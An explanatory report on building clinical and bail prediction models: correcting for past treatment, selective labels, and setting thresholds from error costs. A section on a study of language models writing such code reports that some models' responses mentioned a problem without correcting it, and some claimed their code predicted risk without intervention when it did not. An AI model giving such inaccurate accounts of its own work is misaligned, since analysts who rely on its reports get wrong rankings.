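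Another method, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate. The researchers decided that the neural network was not safe for patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method, instead.

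Heart disease and a history of chest pain posed the same problem as asthma. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, reports that a newer, more transparent model also linked both to a lower risk of death. The rules from the 1990s had not included either condition, so nobody had noticed these patterns, although the neural network had probably learned them too. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, argue that people need to be able to understand and edit models used in health care. But removing only the asthma rule would have left the other two patterns in place.

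Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, an advantage that does not come from the hospital's decisions. A correction for past treatment should leave this benefit in the prediction, because a patient who arrives early may be safer to send home than one who arrives late. The doctors' view that asthma made pneumonia very dangerous suggests that treatment explains most of the low death rate, but the rule alone is not enough to determine how much.

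### Target specification bias

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) gives a general account of such cases in terms of target specification bias, a mismatch between the target as decision-makers define it and the target as the labels represent it. Decision-makers usually want to know what would happen under a hypothetical condition, such as every patient receiving the same care, but labels can only record what happened under the care patients actually received.

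Target specification bias can remain even after a hospital corrects every error in its data, such as a survivor recorded as dead or a disease missed by a diagnostic test. It also differs from the use of a proxy such as spending, because in the pneumonia case the label and the goal were both deaths. A better label cannot fully solve the problem, since nobody can record the deaths that treatment prevented.

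More data from the same hospital would not reveal the bias either, because its doctors would keep giving asthma patients extra care. Tal compares this to a systematic error in measurement, which repeating the measurement does not reduce. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside influences, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists therefore vary the density of the atoms in an atomic clock, predict how the clock would behave at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that prediction in the clock's stated accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to similarly specify the hypothetical condition, estimate how far actual practice departs from it, and report a margin of error.

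A model that captures the patterns in the real world can be called accurate when its task is to forecast events under current practice, since nobody designed it to predict hypothetical patterns. This defence fails when people use the forecast to change that practice. Tal answers it by arguing that the labels are only a stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know.

Deciding which hypothetical condition to use is harder. Tal describes the target in the pneumonia case as the risk of death if all patients received care of the same quality. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs a narrower estimate, that patient's risk of death if sent home. Tal also counts the timeliness of treatment among the things that affect survival. Holding it equal would remove the benefit of arriving early from the estimate, and the admitting doctor should take that benefit into account. Tal accepts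 that patients, doctors and insurers may define the same target differently, and recommends consulting them about what to hold equal.

### Two ways to estimate the outcome without treatment

Zhang and Coston (2026) describe two standard methods for estimating E[*Y*(0) | *X*] from records in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* Both methods assume that an untreated patient's recorded outcome is that patient's *Y*(0), and that treating one person does not affect another. The second assumption can fail when patients compete for the same intensive care beds.

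One method is to train the model only on untreated cases. Its justification has two steps:

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y*(0) | *X*, *T* = 0] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0].

The first equality holds if untreated patients are representative of all patients with the same recorded facts. The second holds because the outcomes recorded for untreated patients are outcomes without treatment. In the worked example, 30 of the 100 untreated patients in group A died, which gives the correct rate of 30%.

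The other method is *inverse probability weighting*. Let *p*₀(*X*) be the probability that a patient with facts *X* goes untreated. Each untreated patient gets a weight *w* = 1/*p*₀(*X*), and each treated patient gets *w* = 0. Then E[*wY* | *X*] = E[*Y*(0) | *X*]. In group A the probability of going untreated is 0.1, so each untreated patient stands for ten, and the 30 deaths count as 300 out of 1,000. In group B every patient has a weight of 1.

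Both methods give 30% for group A and 15% for group B. They can differ when the final model leaves out a fact that influenced treatment. Suppose the hospital wants a single untreated death rate for both groups combined. Among untreated patients, 180 of 1,100 died, or 16.4%. That rate is too low because group A makes up half of all patients but only about a tenth of the untreated ones. Weighting gives the correct figure of 450 out of 2,000, or 22.5%. But weighting also makes the estimate more sensitive to chance, because each untreated death in group A now counts ten times.

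The same weights can correct the test. When a developer measures AUC on the untreated cases with these weights, the correct ranking scores 0.61 and the ranking based on the raw records scores 0.39.

Zhang and Coston also accept a variant of the first method, in which the developer trains on all cases with treatment as an input, then sets that input to "untreated" when making predictions.

### How the assumptions fail

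All these methods assume that doctors had no unmeasured reasons for treatment. This assumption, called *conditional ignorability*, means that among patients with the same recorded facts, treatment is unrelated to how they would fare without it. The estimates depend heavily on this assumption. In group A, 30 untreated patients died, and nobody knows how many of the 900 treated patients would have died without treatment. The records alone are consistent with an untreated death rate anywhere from 3% to 93%.

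Now suppose doctors also consider how breathless each patient is but don't record it. They treat the 900 patients in group A who look worst and leave 100 mild cases untreated, and 10 of those 100 die. Without treatment, 290 of the other 900 would have died, so the true death rate without treatment is still 30%. But both methods give an estimate of 10%, and group A again looks safer than group B.

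Both methods can also overestimate risk. If doctors withhold a harsh treatment from patients too frail to bear it, 60 of the 100 untreated patients might die, and both methods would put group A's risk at 60%. No calculation on the same records can show whether 10%, 30% or 60% is right for the group as a whole. A reviewer has to ask the doctors what they considered when choosing whom to treat, and find out whether the data include it.

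The methods also need some untreated cases of every kind, a condition called *overlap*. If doctors had treated everyone in group A, *p*₀(*X*) would be zero, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Training on untreated cases would fail less visibly, because those cases would all come from group B and the model might give group A the same 15%. With only one untreated patient in group A, the weighted estimate for that group would be either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the patient survived.

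Unlike unmeasured reasons for treatment, a lack of overlap is easy to detect by counting the untreated cases of each kind, but it is often hard to fix. A hospital that sends almost every asthma patient to intensive care has little evidence about how they would do at home, and Tal points out that withholding the extra care to find out may be unethical or illegal.

The two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. Recording more facts about each patient leaves fewer unmeasured reasons for treatment, but it also divides patients into narrower groups, some of which may include no untreated patients. For those groups, the data do not support an estimate of untreated risk, and it is better to have a person decide than to rely on the model's prediction.

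### Selective labels and bail

In the medical examples, doctors know whether a treated patient survived. Sometimes, however, the decision leaves no relevant outcome to record, a problem called *selective labels*. For example, a bank does not learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in bail decisions. American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home, and the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. The data show whether released defendants committed crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Training a model on released defendants is like training one on untreated patients, and it relies on the same assumption. For example, a judge may release young defendants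 only if their parents come to court. If nobody records whose parents came, the model will predict that all young defendants are as safe as those whose parents did.

To deal with this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge 70.

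1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released, all of whom have recorded outcomes.
2. Let the algorithm choose the 20 with the highest predicted risk and count them as jailed.
3. Compare the crimes of the remaining 70 with the crimes of the 70 whom the strict judge released.

If 7 of the 70 defendants the algorithm releases commit a crime, compared with 10 of the 70 the strict judge releases, the algorithm has done better at the same release rate, and nobody has had to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. But the lenient judge chose the first ten people to jail, perhaps for good reasons that are not in the data, so the judge may be responsible for part of the improvement. The comparison also cannot test what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the lenient judge jailed. Simulating that policy means estimating the missing outcomes, which again requires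 the assumption about unmeasured reasons.

In one of the study's policy simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. If a court jailed 300 of every 1,000 defendants and those it released committed 100 crimes, the first option could reduce the crimes to about 75, and the second could reduce the number of people jailed to about 174.

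These gains would be misleading if judges had aims other than minimising crime. For example, a judge may care mainly about violence, and an algorithm could reduce total crime by preventing many thefts while allowing more assaults. A judge may also accept somewhat more crime to reduce racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore examined these aims separately. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities.

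Those results answer the objection only for aims that researchers can measure in the data, not for a judge who releases a defendant because jail would mean losing a job or leaving a child without a parent. The figures also come from simulations in which the court always follows the algorithm. Real judges may not, and using the predictions can itself change later outcomes.

### Whether language models make the correction

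Analysts now ask large language models to write the code for predictive models, and may leave the choice of target to them. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on this task. They ran six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. In each of three settings, past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes:

- In child welfare, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child. The outcome is another report within six months.
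- In health care, the decision is whether to enrol a patient in a care-management programme, and the outcome is the cost of the patient's care.
- In employment, the decision is whether to enrol someone in job training, and the outcome is later earnings.

Each request described the data, gave ten sample rows and asked for Python code. Zhang and Coston varied the guidance across seven versions of the prompt and sent each version 30 times to every model, producing 9,240 responses across four datasets. Another language model was used to classify whether the code used an acceptable method for estimating the outcome without intervention. Its classifications matched an author's in 104 of 105 responses in the main check on newer models. The table gives the share of responses with acceptable code for three of the seven versions.

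| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Initial six | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer five | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Initial six | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Newer five | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Initial six | 99% | 100% | 99% |
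| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer five | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With no guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not correct it in the code. The figure was 40% in health care and 14% in employment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned the problem in 28 of 30 child-welfare responses and corrected it in none, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 corrected it in 24 of 30.

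In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, the response included an explicit warning that its code did not estimate risk without intervention. Predicting the recorded outcome and adding a warning is a defensible reading of a request for a model of new reports to "inform future screening decisions". But an analyst who ran the code without reading the warning would still get the wrong ranking. Misleading claims, such as that a model trained on all children predicts risk without investigation, were rarer. With the three plain-language prompts, they appeared in 8.1% of the initial models' responses and in 2 of the newer models' 1,350.

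The size of the resulting error would vary between settings. Only 0.9% of the health-care records involve enrolment in the programme, so the correction would change average costs very little, though it could matter more among the sickest patients. In child welfare, the agency investigates about half of the reports. In the real county data that inspired this setting, the recorded rate of new reports is 25%, and the estimated rate if nobody investigated is 30%.

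Zhang and Coston suspect that the newer models did well in employment because the data come from a job-training study that is famous among researchers who estimate the effects of interventions. The evidence is mixed. The newer models did far better in employment than in health care, but they named a source or related study in only 1.6% of their employment responses, compared with 26% of their health-care responses. The health-care data are a modified version of synthetic records from Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study is known for a different problem, the use of cost as a proxy for illness. Recognising that study may not have led the models to account for past enrolment.

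The figures of 99% and 100% mean that the code used a suitable method if the assumptions hold. Zhang and Coston did not run the code or check its predictions. When the prompt told the models to train on untreated cases, almost all of them did so, but only 2.4% of the initial models' acceptable responses and 21.1% of the newer models' named an assumption the method requires.

Analysts might not fill these gaps themselves. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study from Anthropic in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86% of choices, such as the outcome measure and the target population. Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts state the target, the past decision and the required assumptions in the prompt, and then check the code. In the child-welfare setting, a reviewer would look for suitable weights, a line that selects the children the agency did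 not investigate, or an investigation variable set to zero during prediction. Code with none of these probably predicts risk under past practice, even if the AI agent describes it differently.

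## Setting the costs of errors and the threshold for acting

Suppose a hospital has chosen the right target and corrected its records for past treatment, so that its model accurately estimates each pneumonia patient's risk of dying if treated at home. A doctor still has to decide how high the risk must be to justify a hospital bed, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If nobody considers this, the hospital may use the 50% cut-off that is the default in much software, which treats both mistakes as equally bad.

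### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the event will occur if nobody acts. Let *cFP* be the cost of a false positive and *cFN* the cost of a false negative, each compared with the correct action in the same case. Someone who acts makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *cFP*. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *cFN*. Acting is at least as good as holding back when

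(1 − *p*) × *cFP* ≤ *p* × *cFN*,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *cFP* / (*cFP* + *cFN*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, since doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. For tornado warnings, *cFN* is Peirce's *P* and *cFP* is *L*. Finley's break-even figure of 2.6 false alarms per correct warning is equivalent to a threshold of 28%.

The table applies the formula to a patient with a 3% risk, taking the cost of one false positive as the unit.

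| *cFP* : *cFN* | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 0.97 | 0.03 | Hold back |
| 1 : 19 | 5% | 0.97 | 0.57 | Hold back |
| 1 : 99 | 1% | 0.97 | 2.97 | Act |

The same prediction therefore justifies opposite decisions. Ratios as extreme as 1:99 occur in practice. *Utility of pre‐operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri‐operative blood tests*, a study of hip and knee replacements, considers thresholds from 0.1% to 1%. To identify one patient who needs a transfusion, a clinician would accept 999 unnecessary rounds of blood tests at the lowest threshold and 99 at the highest.

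In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) credit Pauker and Kassirer (1975, 1980) with the first medical derivation of the threshold. Elkan (2001) derived it again for machine learning.

### What the formula assumes

The formula requires calibrated probabilities. If a model's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, a doctor who applies a 5% threshold will treat patients whose real risk is 2.5%. The decision depends on whether the probabilities are right near the threshold, so good calibration on average is not enough.

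This way of setting the threshold also assumes that each decision is separate, so that admitting one patient doesn't take a bed from another or change the cost of the next mistake. Finally, using a single threshold for everyone requires the same cost ratio in every case. Suppose a missed tumour is 16 times as bad as an unnecessary operation for most patients, which gives a threshold of about 6%. For a frail patient, the operation may be twice as dangerous and the benefit of finding the tumour half as large, so the ratio falls to 4 to 1 and the threshold rises to 20%.

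### Where the costs come from

The simplest way to get a cost ratio is to ask how many unnecessary interventions someone would accept to catch one real case. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of surgery for ovarian tumours. If detecting one cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, the risk threshold for operating is 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%. Someone more worried about missing a cancer might accept 99, which lowers the threshold to 1%.

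Another way to set the threshold is to measure what happens to patients. Wynants and colleagues estimate the share who die or suffer severe illness in each case: 95% when doctors miss a cancer, 15% when they detect it, 5% when they operate on a benign tumour, and none when they correctly leave a benign tumour alone. Some women with cancer fare badly even when doctors find it, so missing a cancer raises the share by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points. Operating on a benign tumour raises it by 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), again about 6%.

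The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Wynants and colleagues report how often ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, is right at various thresholds in a group where 41% of the tumours were malignant. Applying those rates to 1,000 women gives the approximate figures below. The last column counts women who die or become severely ill because of an error.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | Unnecessary interventions | All errors | Women seriously harmed |
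|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (from the costs) | 8 | 230 | 238 | 18 |
| 31% (fewest errors) | 49 | 89 | 138 | 44 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 | 82 |

A statistician who chose the threshold with the fewest errors in the data would set it at 31%, and more than twice as many women would come to serious harm as at 6%. The chosen threshold would also vary from sample to sample, especially if the samples were small.

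Wynants and colleagues warn that reliable figures for measured outcomes are rarely available and may not hold in another country or a later decade. Someone also has to decide which outcomes belong on the same scale. In the figures above, a death and a severe complication count equally, and pain and worry are given no weight.

Published guidelines are a third source of cost ratios, since any threshold implies one. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* explains that a person who treats everyone above a threshold and nobody below it must be indifferent about whether to treat a patient exactly at it. The number of false positives they would accept per true positive is therefore (1 − threshold)/threshold. NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, recommends urgent referral for most symptoms that carry at least a 3% risk of cancer.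 That implies accepting about 32 referrals of people without cancer for each person with it. Few recommendations in NICE's previous guideline corresponded to a risk below 5%, which implies a ratio of 19 to 1. The committee says it weighed the financial and clinical costs of referring more people.

A guideline's threshold may reflect more than the costs of errors. AHA's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a guide from the American Heart Association, explains why US doctors may now consider cholesterol-lowering drugs for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is only 3%. One reason is that statins did more good than harm in trials among people at that level of risk. Another is that a newer model produces estimates 40–50% lower than its predecessor's, so a 3% threshold on the new model selects about as many people as 5% did on the old one. This second reason concerns keeping the number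 of patients steady, not the harm of each error. Because the right threshold depends on the model, a hospital should check which model a guideline's threshold was set for before adopting it.

### Whose costs count

People's answers to the question about unnecessary interventions can differ widely. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals about scans for bowel cancer. Participants chose between a standard scan and an enhanced one that would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people but cause more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. Each participant made this choice for a fixed set of false-alarm numbers, and the researchers worked out from the answers how many false alarms that person would accept.

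The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false positives to detect one extra cancer, and the median professional accepted 1,250. The experiment offered no more than 4,250, so the patients' median might have been higher with a larger maximum. A quarter of all participants still chose the enhanced scan at that level. For detecting one extra polyp, a growth that may become cancerous, the medians were 22 for patients and 6 for professionals.

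Taken literally, these answers make the scan pointless, because giving everyone a colonoscopy without it would lead to far fewer unnecessary procedures per cancer than either group said it would accept. Only 0.2% of the people in the scenario had cancer, so there would be 499 unnecessary procedures for each cancer. Participants had also been told that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, a rate at which 4,250 unnecessary procedures would cause eight or nine perforations. Some may have knowingly accepted that trade-off, but the answers are a weak basis for a threshold because about a third of those who at first accepted even the highest number of false alarms changed their minds after the researchers stressed the potential harms.

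*Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a survey of 1,018 people in the UK. Participants read about the lifetime benefits and harms of screening, then chose between two screening programmes and no screening. About two-thirds belonged to groups that would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers or deaths and did only harm. No cost ratio describes this majority's choices. Roughly a quarter of participants balanced benefits against harms. The majority may value the reassurance of a clear result, which the survey did not include as a benefit, or they may have misunderstood the task. Most participants found it difficult, and the survey did not test their understanding.

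Institutions disagree as well. Wynants and colleagues note that in 2013 two American heart organisations lowered the accepted risk threshold for preventive treatment, and that a US government task force later raised it. A hospital with a long waiting list has reason to set a higher threshold than its patients would, because an unnecessary referral delays someone else's care. A calculation for society as a whole would also include costs such as lost working time. In bail decisions, a false positive harms a defendant who is jailed unnecessarily and a false negative harms the victim of a crime, so neither person can fairly set the ratio alone.

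Wynants and colleagues think patients' views should ultimately count for more than doctors' when the two differ. When a decision mainly affects one person and there is time to discuss it, a doctor can give the patient the probability and let the patient choose a threshold. Couples deciding whether to begin fertility treatment are one example. Emergency departments need a threshold in advance, and so does any service where treating one person can mean another goes without. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to settle the thresholds with clinicians and patients before they analyse a model's usefulness, and to expect a range. Researchers who chose them afterwards could pick whichever threshold makes the model look most useful.

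### Whether scientists can leave the costs to others

Philosophers of science have long argued about who should make such judgements. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid them. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

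Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the choice to people who know what is at stake. He added that no single standard of acceptance could suit every use. A vaccine that is safe enough for animals may not be safe enough for children, so a scientist who declares it "safe" serves one group badly. The same objection applies to a model that labels patients "high-risk" without giving a probability.

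Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. In his view, a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure, and must have judged the evidence for it sufficient. Heather Douglas developed the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to classify ambiguous tissue samples as cancerous or not, and different experts classified the same slides differently. Counting doubtful samples as cancerous could lead to unnecessary regulation, while dismissing them could leave people exposed to a poison. These choices affect the data that scientists later use to calculate a probability.

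Predictive modelling involves many choices of this kind, such as what to do about a patient with no recorded outcome. Dominitz and Manski's results help show when Jeffrey's division of labour works. Dominitz and Manski measure decisions by *regret*, the loss from a decision compared with the best one available to someone who knew the true probabilities. If a model's probabilities are correct, researchers can publish them without knowing anyone's error costs, and every user who applies the right threshold will have zero regret. Zero regret is no longer guaranteed if the model is incorrect.

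In one calculation, doctors treat four equal-sized groups of patients, and the right threshold for every group is 50%. A model that fits a straight line through the four risks can lead to an average regret of up to 0.34, on a scale where 1 is the difference between good health and untreated illness. Choosing another threshold to compensate for the model's errors reduces the maximum to 0.30. If doctors know that risk never falls from one group to the next, the maximum is only 0.08 at the 50% threshold. Jeffrey's reply is therefore a good rule for well-tested models, but researchers should still tell users about the choices that could have changed the probabilities.

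### When the costs or probabilities are uncertain

The people responsible can often agree only on a range, for example that a missed case is between 10 and 100 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The threshold for treating is then a risk between 1% and 9.1%. Everyone would treat a patient with a 15% risk and send home a patient with a 0.5% risk, so they need to settle their disagreement only for patients in between. If few patients fall there, further argument about the ratio may not be worth the time.

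For the rest, one option is *minimax regret*, which means choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret. Dominitz and Manski apply it to a patient when the probability of illness is uncertain but the costs are known, assuming that treatment fully neutralises the disease. If the doctor chooses wrongly, regret is then the distance between the true probability and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 6% and the probability lies between 2% and 12%. The maximum regret is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points for treating and 12 − 6 = 6 for not treating, so under this rule the doctor treats. In general, the doctor treats when the midpoint of the range, here 7%, is above the threshold.

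Dominitz and Manski also set up the problem for uncertain costs but do not solve it in general. In one case that is easy to solve, a patient has a known risk of 3%, the cost of an unnecessary treatment is 1, and the cost of a missed case is somewhere between 10 and 100.

- If the doctor holds back, regret is greatest when a missed case costs 100. It is 0.03 × 100 − 0.97 × 1 = 2.03.
- If the doctor treats, regret is greatest when a missed case costs 10. It is 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.67.

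The rule recommends treatment, as it would for any risk above 1.8%. But the same range of ratios can lead to the opposite advice. If people are sure how bad a missed case is but unsure how bad unnecessary treatment is, the missed case has a cost of 1 and the unnecessary treatment a cost between 0.01 and 0.1. The maximum regret is then 0.020 for holding back and 0.067 for treating, so the rule recommends holding back, and would recommend treatment only for risks above 5.2%. People who supply a range of ratios must therefore also say which cost they are unsure of.

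Minimax regret does not depend on how likely each value in the range is. In the first version, if one member of the group insisted that a missed case might cost 1,000, the threshold would fall from 1.8% to 0.2%, even if the others found that figure implausible. The rule is most useful when everyone accepts the ends of the range and nobody can defend a probability for the values between them.

Dominitz and Manski show that using one conventional threshold for everybody, as an institution may be tempted to do when it is uncertain about costs, can be worse than having no predictions. Suppose half of the patients should be treated if their risk is above 10%, and the other half only if it is above 90%. Without predictions, treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second leads to an average regret of at most 0.10. With perfectly accurate predictions and a common threshold of 50%,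 average regret can reach 0.40, because doctors may leave people in the first group untreated at a risk of 50% and treat people in the second at 51%.

### When the number of places sets the cut-off

A service with limited places cannot always act on everyone above the threshold. Suppose a clinic's error costs give a threshold of 5%, and its 1,000 patients consist of 50 with a risk of 20%, 150 with a risk of 8% and 800 with a risk of 2%. The clinic would like to treat the 200 patients in the first two groups. If it has only 100 places and the error costs are the same for every patient, it should treat those at highest risk first, which means all 50 at 20% and 50 of those at 8%.

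The cut-off is now 8% because the clinic has too few places. A reviewer who converted it into a cost ratio would wrongly conclude that the clinic values a detected case at only 11.5 unnecessary treatments, when the true ratio is 19. One more place would go to a patient with a risk of 8%, for an expected gain of 0.08 × 19 − 0.92 × 1 = 0.6 times the cost of an unnecessary treatment. The clinic can compare that gain with the price of expanding.

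With 300 places, the clinic should leave 100 empty, because treating a patient with a 2% risk has an expected loss of 0.6. A rule that fills every place would treat those patients. A percentile cut-off, such as the 97th percentile in the care-management programme, has the same problem because it selects the same share of patients in a healthy year as in an epidemic.

Ranking patients by risk is correct only when the error costs are the same for every patient. Otherwise the clinic should rank them by the expected gain from treatment, *p* × *cFN* − (1 − *p*) × *cFP*. A patient with an 8% risk who would benefit greatly from treatment may then rank above one with a 20% risk who would benefit only a little.

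### Applying the costs during training or afterwards

Developers can account for error costs after training, by setting the threshold, or during training. Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a penalty for inaccurate predictions. To build in a cost ratio of 1:99, developers multiply the penalty by 99 for every case where the event occurred.

This changes what the model's output means. Consider a large group of similar cases in which a share *p* are positive, and let the model give them all the output *q*. With the usual logarithmic penalty and a weight *w* on positive cases, the average loss is

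−*w* × *p* × log *q* − (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *q*).

The loss is smallest when *wp*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which gives

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

With *w* = 99 and *p* = 1%, the output is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.99) = 50%. In theory, a 50% cut-off on the weighted model therefore leads to the same decisions as a 1% threshold on an ordinary one. Applying the 1% threshold to the weighted output counts the costs twice, and a hospital that did so would treat anyone with a real risk above about 0.01%. A doctor who read the "50%" as a probability would greatly overestimate the patient's risk, which is 1%.

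The two approaches can differ in practice because no model learns perfectly. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared them using neural networks on two tasks: detecting diseases in chest X-rays, and sorting the small photographs of the CIFAR collections, a standard image-recognition test, into 10 or 100 classes. In most experiments, one class received 99 times the weight of any other. The researchers trained one set of models with the weights and another without them, then adjusted the second set's predictions using a version of the formula above. They repeated each experiment five times and scored both sets on the weighted loss, which only the first set had been trained to reduce.

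| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (10 classes) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (100 classes) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

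Adjusting afterwards was better on average in every case, and in all but infiltration its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. A further X-ray experiment gave a 3.7% reduction, using weights that compensated for how rare each condition was. The effect on final decisions was smaller, because a better probability changes a decision only if it moves to the other side of the threshold. The study's measure of the classifications' value rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for an enlarged heart or infiltration.

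Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing learning from choosing. Heavy weights lead to the right choices given what a model has learned, but they can reduce how much its loss falls when it learns to tell cases apart. Suppose a model could learn to distinguish X-rays with a 20% chance of pneumonia from others with a 60% chance. Without weights, its outputs would change from a single figure to 20% and 60%. With a weight of 99, the outputs would be 96% and 99%, so the distinction would hardly affect the loss. Increasing all the weights together does not help, because developers would have to make the training steps smaller to compensate.

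Weighted training did worse in the experiments, but they do not isolate the cause. Another possible explanation is that heavy weights make the result depend on relatively few cases, which increases the effect of chance. Autor and colleagues consider a version of this explanation and object that, if it were right, unweighted models would also have an advantage when nobody adjusts their outputs. Without adjustment, however, unweighted models did significantly worse than weighted models on the weighted measures.

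That last finding suggests that a weighted model is better than an unweighted one if a program will apply a fixed 50% cut-off and nobody can change it or adjust the output. Weighting might also help where the early stages of learning are very easy, because it strengthens the training signal at very low or very high probabilities. With a weight of 99, for example, cases at 0.5% and 2% get outputs of 33% and 67%. If the threshold is 1%, the decision depends on telling those cases apart. A developer who suspects that weighting would help in this way can train both versions and compare them on held-out cases. Otherwise, training without weights is the better default, and it lets the hospital change its error costs without training a new model.

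### Language models given the costs in words

A hospital or bank may instead describe a case and its costs to a language model and ask what to do. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models apply the costs correctly. The six models had 2 to 12 billion parameters and came from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. Organisations use such models when data must stay on their own computers or when larger models would be too slow or expensive. Earlier tests found the leading models imperfect but fairly coherent.

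The researchers wrote 200 short case descriptions from 20 public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and education. They first asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same facts and a decision to make, and asked for both a probability and an action. In one case, a student may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold for offering support is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The prompts never stated the threshold. The experiment used five cost ratios and described each in eight ways, including as an insurance purchase and as a bet.

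This design separates two errors. A model may change its probability when only the costs have changed, or recommend an action that contradicts the probability in the same answer. Both were common. When asked to answer without written reasoning, each model contradicted its own probability in between a quarter and a half of its decisions, and larger models were barely better. The probabilities also moved by 16 to 24 percentage points once costs appeared, after allowing for random variation between answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to 5–8% of decisions in the three most capable models but left the others at 15% or more.

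Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples that each paired a model's original probability with the action that follows from it. Afterwards, answers without reasoning contradicted the stated probability less often in every model, including on subjects left out of the training. The shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points. With written reasoning, the three most capable models got fewer than 2% of their decisions wrong when the costs appeared in a familiar form.

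When training left out a whole type of description, such as bets and trades, answers without reasoning were still wrong on that type in 16–43% of cases. Three of the models that reasoned in writing did worse on such descriptions than before fine-tuning. An organisation that fine-tunes a model should therefore test it on costs described the way its own staff describe them. The study also measures only whether probabilities and actions agree, so a model could pass with wrong probabilities.

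In another experiment, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length. In the student example, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a sentence saying that the support takes about 45 minutes. No threshold exists without that cost, so the correct response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Without fine-tuning or written reasoning, the models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11–43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the rest. The fine-tuned models still chose the wrong action in 12–27% of the cases where both costs were present.

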